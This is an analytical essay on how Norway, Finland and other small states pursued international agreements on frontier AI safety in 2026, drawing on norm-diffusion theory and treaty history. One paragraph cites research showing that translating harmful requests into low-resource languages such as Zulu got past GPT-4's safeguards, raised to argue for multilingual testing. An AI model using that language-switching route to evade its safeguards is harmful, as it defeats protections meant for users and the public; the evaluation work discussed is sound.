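On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom the next day.

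Only five of the call's 20 countries were among these nine. Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia and Moldova had signed in September but not in Paris. The Paris declaration added France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and unlike the September text, it was open to companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Google, Meta and the United States did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

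The declaration cites the Finland–Norway call but follows its three requests to different degrees. It replaces mandatory testing with a promise by developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories follow the request for common standards and shared incident reports most closely, planning a common framework for evaluating models, a public store of non-sensitive results, and rapid alerts about serious incidents. The declaration leaves out the proposed institution, and the signatories will instead explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

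The declaration is more demanding than the call in one respect, because developers promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the possible gap in the AI Act for tests before release, although a company that breaks the promise faces no fine.

The governments also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. This commitment adds nothing where no such standards exist. Norway has no AI law yet, and in Finland the European Commission, rather than a national authority, supervises frontier models.

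Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The exact text is also in some doubt. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian version does not. Canada also lists ten companies, while the Netherlands lists nine, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Governments can leave such differences unresolved in a political statement, but they would have to settle them before they could enforce a treaty.

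### Norway's agreements with its neighbours

Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced on 6 November that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), the ministry presented this as a follow-up to the call. At the same meeting, ministers agreed that the region relied too much on a few providers of critical digital services, and pointed to closer cooperation on buying cloud connections and protecting undersea cables. The Nordic governments also support New Nordics AI, a centre that opened in 2025, but it mainly helps companies and public bodies use AI.

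The Nordic-Baltic group includes Sweden and Lithuania, so Norway will have regular chances to win their support for the call. The timing is also good because Lithuania chairs the Council of the EU in the first half of 2027. The group's six EU members, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden, could agree on a position at its meetings and defend it together in Brussels. Norway could help write that position even though it cannot vote for it.

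On 12 November, Micaelsen and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers computing, defence, research and safety. Most important for frontier models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's advisory unit, plan to share good practice in testing and exchange knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced AI.

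The table shows what each initiative creates on paper.

| Initiative | Legal duty | Money or staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland–Norway call | None | None | None, though it asks companies to give evaluators access |
| Paris declaration | None | None specified | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Nordic-Baltic priority for 2027 | None | None announced | None |
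| UK–Norway statement | Explicitly none | Whatever each side has available | No direct access; AISI can share knowledge |

### How small states spread norms

Norway cannot force OpenAI to change a model by threatening to close the Norwegian market, which is too small to matter much to the company. But it can choose a good moment, use its reputation and persuade others to meet or sign. Støre and Stubb published a short text just before the UN week, which gave other leaders something to support when journalists would be asking them about AI anyway. Other smaller states can use the same methods. Switzerland, for example, is due to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

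Political scientists call people or governments that try to establish new standards of behaviour "norm entrepreneurs". In *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002), Christine Ingebritsen argued that the Nordic countries had strengthened international norms on the environment, peacemaking and aid despite having little military or economic power. Part of their authority came from following the same norms at home. Norway gives a large share of its income in aid, so it has the authority to ask others to give more. It has less authority on AI while it has no AI law of its own. A weakness of Ingebritsen's argument is that it relies on fields in which the Nordic countries were already known for success.

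Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such norms spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, a few advocates persuade some governments. If enough governments adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which others follow partly because they don't want to be left out. Finally, people come to take it for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely came before about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm, and that it also depended on "critical states", without which the norm could not achieve its purpose.

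A third of the UN's members is about 64 states, and fewer than a third of that number had signed the call in September. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, but the need for support from critical states is hard to avoid. For frontier models, those states are the United States and China, and neither signed the call or the Paris declaration. France and the United Kingdom matter more than most countries because France has Mistral and the UK has AISI and much of Google DeepMind, so their signatures in Paris were real progress.

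### A success and a failure

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the best-known success of this kind. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out, but 122 countries signed that December. Legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and governments have destroyed more than 50 million of them.

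Norms can also weaken. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine-ban treaty in December 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026, because all four wanted to be able to use mines against a Russian invasion. Eight months later, Finland's president asked other governments to accept limits on AI.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has not achieved its main aim. Norway hosted the first of the conferences that led to it, in 2013, and Austria and Ireland helped to lead the negotiations. By then, Norway had a new government and, as a NATO member, did not take part. The text was supported by 122 countries and has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and there is no sign that the treaty has led to the removal of any warheads.

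Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI developers are concentrated in a few countries that value them highly, whereas dozens of countries had landmines and could give them up without losing much. But OpenAI and Google want to sell their models in Europe, while nuclear-armed states don't need anyone else's permission to keep their weapons. An AI norm can therefore affect developers without their home government's consent if a large enough market makes it a condition of sale.

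### Technical capacity as a source of influence

A government that can test AI models itself does not have to rely on developers' claims about how dangerous the models are, and other governments will want to see its results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has this kind of influence. It has a budget of about £66 million a year, and several leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release, though they could withdraw that access.

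No smaller European state seems to have a public institute with comparable access. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the Norwegian government was working on a new AI safety strategy in October, so Norway may decide to do more in this field. The agreement with AISI could give Norway some of the knowledge it needs, but AISI's agreements with developers may limit what AISI can share.

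Smaller European states are also missing from the main network of such institutes, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched at the Seoul summit in 2024. The UK government announced there that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor incidents. In their mission statement, the members planned to test models together and to share the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate". The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, so Estonia depends on it for the results, while Norway, which is outside the EU, has no seat. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In Paris, the signatories recognised that the network could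 make evaluations accessible to more countries, but they did not offer any country membership.

Singapore, which has about as many people as Denmark, has an AI safety institute and has helped to lead the network's joint tests, so a small population does not prevent a state from doing this work. One of the tests, in 2025, examined how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages. The testers did not need special access because they used two models, from Mistral and Google, that anyone can download.

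A similar specialty could suit the Nordic and Baltic countries. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach found that users could often get around GPT-4's safeguards by translating a harmful request into a language such as Zulu. Newer models may not have this weakness, but someone has to check, and developers are unlikely to employ many people who speak Estonian or Icelandic. An institute with that expertise could offer it in exchange for early access to a model.

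Cost is a reason for smaller states to set up an AI security institute jointly. The UK spends a little under £1 per resident on its AI Security Institute each year. At the same rate, Norway alone would have just over £5 million, while the eight Nordic-Baltic countries together would have about £33 million, enough for a serious team if they could hire the specialists. Norway could propose a joint institute during its 2027 chairmanship, though its announced plans do not mention one.

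### Symbolic gestures or a first step?

When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Micaelsen what a call changes, he conceded that it was a fair question. He said, however, that Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen).

Critics can point out that the signatories have promised no money or legislation, and that the governments with most control over frontier models are absent. They could also call the apparent success luck, in Brian Barry's sense. The heads of the leading companies were already asking for oversight, and *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the proposal for an international body echoed one from Anthropic. France was also pursuing the subject at the UN at the time. Macron might well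 have held the Paris meeting, and OpenAI might have signed much the same text, if Støre and Stubb had done nothing. The declaration cites their call, so its drafters knew of it, but they may not have needed it.

Supporters of these initiatives can reply that binding rules often start this way. In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing UN resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted one unanimously in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Ireland had no nuclear weapons to bargain with, but the United States and the Soviet Union both came to want such a treaty. The later ban on nuclear weapons never had that kind of support.

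At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By the end of 2025, such frameworks were part of the EU's code of practice, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish them. This is good evidence that voluntary promises about frontier models can become rules within two years. However, the EU and California could make this change because they have both large markets and the power to legislate, a combination that Norway and Finland lack on their own.

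The EU is therefore the most realistic place to turn parts of the call into law. The Commission could, for example, propose narrowing the AI Act's exclusion for testing before release, or requiring independent evaluation of the most capable models. Its president has signed a text supporting such evaluation but has not promised to propose legislation.

The EU governments that signed the call in September could also block an amendment that would weaken the existing duties on frontier models. Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain together have about 38% of the Union's population, which is enough to do so. They would have to treat the call as a reason to vote together, and they would need Germany, because the other seven have only about 19%.
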